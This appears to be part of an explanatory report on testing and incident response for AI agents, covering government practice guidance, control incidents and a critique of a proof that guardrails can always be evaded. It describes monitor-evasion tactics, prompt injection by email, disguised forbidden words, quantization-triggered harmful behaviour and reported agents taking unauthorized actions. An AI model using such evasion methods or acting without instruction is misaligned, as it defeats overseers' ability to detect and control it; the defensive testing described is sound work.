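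Participants also warned that attacks and failures may develop faster than people can respond. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, which it last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). NIST is considering one part on cyberattacks against AI and another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, but MeriTalk found no deadlines in the plan.

### Turning the key practices into tests

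The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. They are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the office company can adapt many of them into tests.

| Key practice | Test for the office assistant | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Use a test program to contact addresses outside the approved list | Share of attempts blocked |
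| 3. Monitoring | Place a decoy file outside the assistant's permitted area, then open it with a test agent | Whether the alarm sounds, and how quickly |
| 4. Securing the monitors | Add text to the assistant's output that tells a monitoring model to ignore the attack | Detection rate with and without the text |
| 5. Evidence | Ask investigators who missed the drill to reconstruct it from the logs | Share of actions they identify correctly |
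| 6. Shutdown | Trigger an alarm, and in a separate run switch off the monitor | Time until the last agent stops |
| 7. Recovery | Replay the recorded actions against the new controls | How far the actions get before a control stops them |
| 8. Contacting affected parties | Have the team notify a stand-in for another company | Time until the stand-in has enough information to act |

The agencies call the decoys canaries, but in privacy tests, canaries are fake records in training data. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that the practices call for shutdown policies covering monitor failures and tampering as well as unintended activity, so the shutdown test needs two runs.

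Replaying the recorded actions is more reliable than sending the assistant the original email again, because the assistant might respond differently. But a new control that blocks only the attacker's old address would pass the replay, so the company should also repeat it with changes to the address, the file and the order of the actions.

Recovery is especially hard if an incident happens during training. National Law Review reports that developers should avoid reinforcing the behavior that led to the incident or making future problems harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalizes a model whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model may learn to evade the monitor while still breaking the rule. The retest should therefore include a monitor or human reviewers that the developer didn't use in training.

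The guidance asks organizations to start or resume work only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, which is harder to test. An auditor can check whether leaders approved the decision, but their approval doesn't show that the risk was low.

### Attacked agents and uninstructed agents

The practices focus on control incidents, in which an agent breaches its operator's controls without being instructed to. The agencies count actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as "instructed", so they don't treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They describe AI as the source of a control incident, and a system or information as the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own.

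Control incidents fall outside the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues because they involve no attacker whose goals and knowledge a tester could describe. An assistant could therefore pass the tests for every relevant NISTAML identifier and still send files to strangers unprompted.

According to the TechRadar article, four AI developers made roughly 30 disclosures between July and October 2026 of agents taking unauthorized actions during training or evaluation. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. Because companies choose what to disclose, we can't use this count to estimate how often such incidents happen, but it is enough reason to test separately for uninstructed actions.

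The article criticizes the guidance for leaving attacked agents out of its definition and for omitting accounts and access tokens from its list of things to monitor. The second criticism seems stronger, because NIST's general incident guidance already covers attacks, and an email provider's log is independent evidence that the agent doesn't write.

During the first hour of an incident, the response team may not know whether anyone attacked the assistant. The company should run two drills in which the assistant leaks the same file, one with a malicious email and one without. The team should be able to contain both leaks before it knows the cause. Afterward, investigators should be able to tell which leak the email caused, because a better email filter won't fix an assistant that leaks files on its own.

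### NIST's mathematical argument for continuous updating

In June 2026, NIST publicized a proof by Apostol Vassilev, its taxonomy's lead author, as a reason to continuously monitor and update AI defenses. NIST claimed that there will always be a prompt that gets an AI system to disregard its rules. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's result that a finite set of rules can't prove every true mathematical statement.

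The argument begins with three premises:

- An organization's policy makes some prompts unacceptable. There are infinitely many of them, because adding harmless text to an unacceptable prompt creates a longer one.
- Every decision an AI system makes is a computation.
- A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof. It accepts the statement only if it is true and the proof verifies it.

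According to the theorem, for any checker there is a true statement it will never accept, whatever proof it receives. Vassilev infers from this that, for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt and n is a number. The statement is false if x is a million repetitions of the letter "a" and n is large, because a short program can print x. It is true for most long random strings. There are fewer than 2^(n+1) programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

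A search program could try every unacceptable prompt with every possible proof and output the first prompt x for which the checker accepts the statement. The program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, and n = 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits to write. If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.

If the search program output x, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the statement that the checker accepted would be false. But the checker accepts only true statements, so the search never finds such a prompt. This means the checker never accepts the statement for any unacceptable prompt, even though the statement is true for infinitely many of them.

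### Why the theorem doesn't prove the practical claim

A guardrail only has to decide whether to block a prompt, which doesn't require calculating the length of the shortest program that could output it. Vassilev mentions "x is an adversarial prompt that Π deems unacceptable", where Π is the policy, as a possible statement for a checker, but his proof uses the statement about program length.

For example, suppose a policy forbids every prompt containing the letters "bomb", and a filter searches for those letters. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, but no forbidden prompt can get past the filter. This would be a poor policy because people could ask about explosives in other words, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that some prompt will evade any policy.

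Real models limit prompt length, so Vassilev gives a second theorem for a finite set of prompts. In one of the proof's two cases, programs of n bits or less can output every unacceptable prompt, so the statement about program length is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts none of these statements. But a checker should reject false statements, so this case doesn't produce the true statement needed to prove the theorem.

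In the other case, the earlier argument can work if n is large enough, but the statement is still about program length. A complete list of acceptable and unacceptable prompts would be a perfect filter in principle, but nobody could build one for a real model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens.

Vassilev's practical argument is stronger. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a request for history, academic discussion or attack instructions, and a filter may not distinguish these. Attackers can also disguise a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, or approach a forbidden subject gradually over a long conversation.

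Experiments with adaptive attacks give further reason to keep testing, although permissions that ordinary software enforces can hold against any wording.

NIST recommends having red teams search for new attacks, updating guardrails against them, and preparing to limit harm and recover quickly. This advice is sensible even without the theorem. The aim is to make finding an attack take too much effort, but the theorem does not estimate that effort. The company could estimate it by recording how long skilled testers take to find a working attack before and after each update.

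No one seems to have published a reply to the proof yet, so it is unclear whether Vassilev would answer these objections with a different proof.

### Narrower limits in the taxonomy

The taxonomy is more cautious, suggesting that fully robust systems "may be mathematically impossible without additional assumptions". Vassilev and colleagues cite several results about particular tasks, including Tramèr's finding that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to robust classification, which is itself difficult. Adding a detector therefore doesn't make the problem easier in theory, although it might stop some attacks in practice.

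Fang and colleagues proved that no detector can always identify inputs from a different source than the training data when the two sources overlap. For example, if an ordinary photograph and an attacker's photograph can be identical, no detector can tell which is which from the image alone.

Goldwasser and colleagues described backdoors that are undetectable in theory, but Vassilev and colleagues say it isn't yet clear whether such backdoors are practical. All these results concern detection, so the supplier's drills should include an attack that its detector misses. Someone would then have to notice the harm, perhaps from a driver's report.

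Formal verification could give stronger guarantees, but it is expensive, so it has mostly been used where regulations require it, such as in aviation. Researchers still need to adapt it to software that changes often.

### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of a system and the attacks that testers tried on it. Some changes should prompt a new test even if the old result was good.

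| Change | Tests to run first |
|---|---|
| A new or updated model | The main attack tests, with time to develop new attacks |
| A new tool or permission | Attempts to misuse the tool, and a drill to revoke its access |
| A new data source | Poisoning tests if the model trains on it, or hidden instructions if an agent reads it |
| A new or changed defense | Attacks designed for that defense, and tests of normal performance |
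| Compression of the model | The main attack tests on the compressed version |
| A newly published attack | The published attack, then a version adapted to the system |

Developers can easily overlook compression as a reason to test again because they may think of it only as a way to save memory. Quantization, a common method, stores a model's numbers less precisely, for example with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 32. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the resulting errors can make a model more vulnerable. They also cite research in which a language model appeared harmless at full precision but became harmful after quantization. The supplier therefore needs to test the file that goes into the car as well as the original.

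A model that gains a new type of input needs new tests. If the office assistant starts reading images as well as text, an attacker could put instructions in either or both. Vassilev and colleagues report that combining types of data doesn't necessarily make a model more robust, and that defenses designed for attacks on one type of data may fail when an attacker changes several at once.

The company can save its successful attack emails and rerun them after every small change. If an update blocks them all, the company should still try new ones, because the developer may have trained the model on similar attacks. It should also run a short test on a schedule, since the developer of a rented model may change it without notice.

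Recovery drills go out of date for other reasons too. The engineer who knew how to restore the old model might leave, or the company might switch email providers. Either change is a reason to repeat the drill, even if the assistant is the same.
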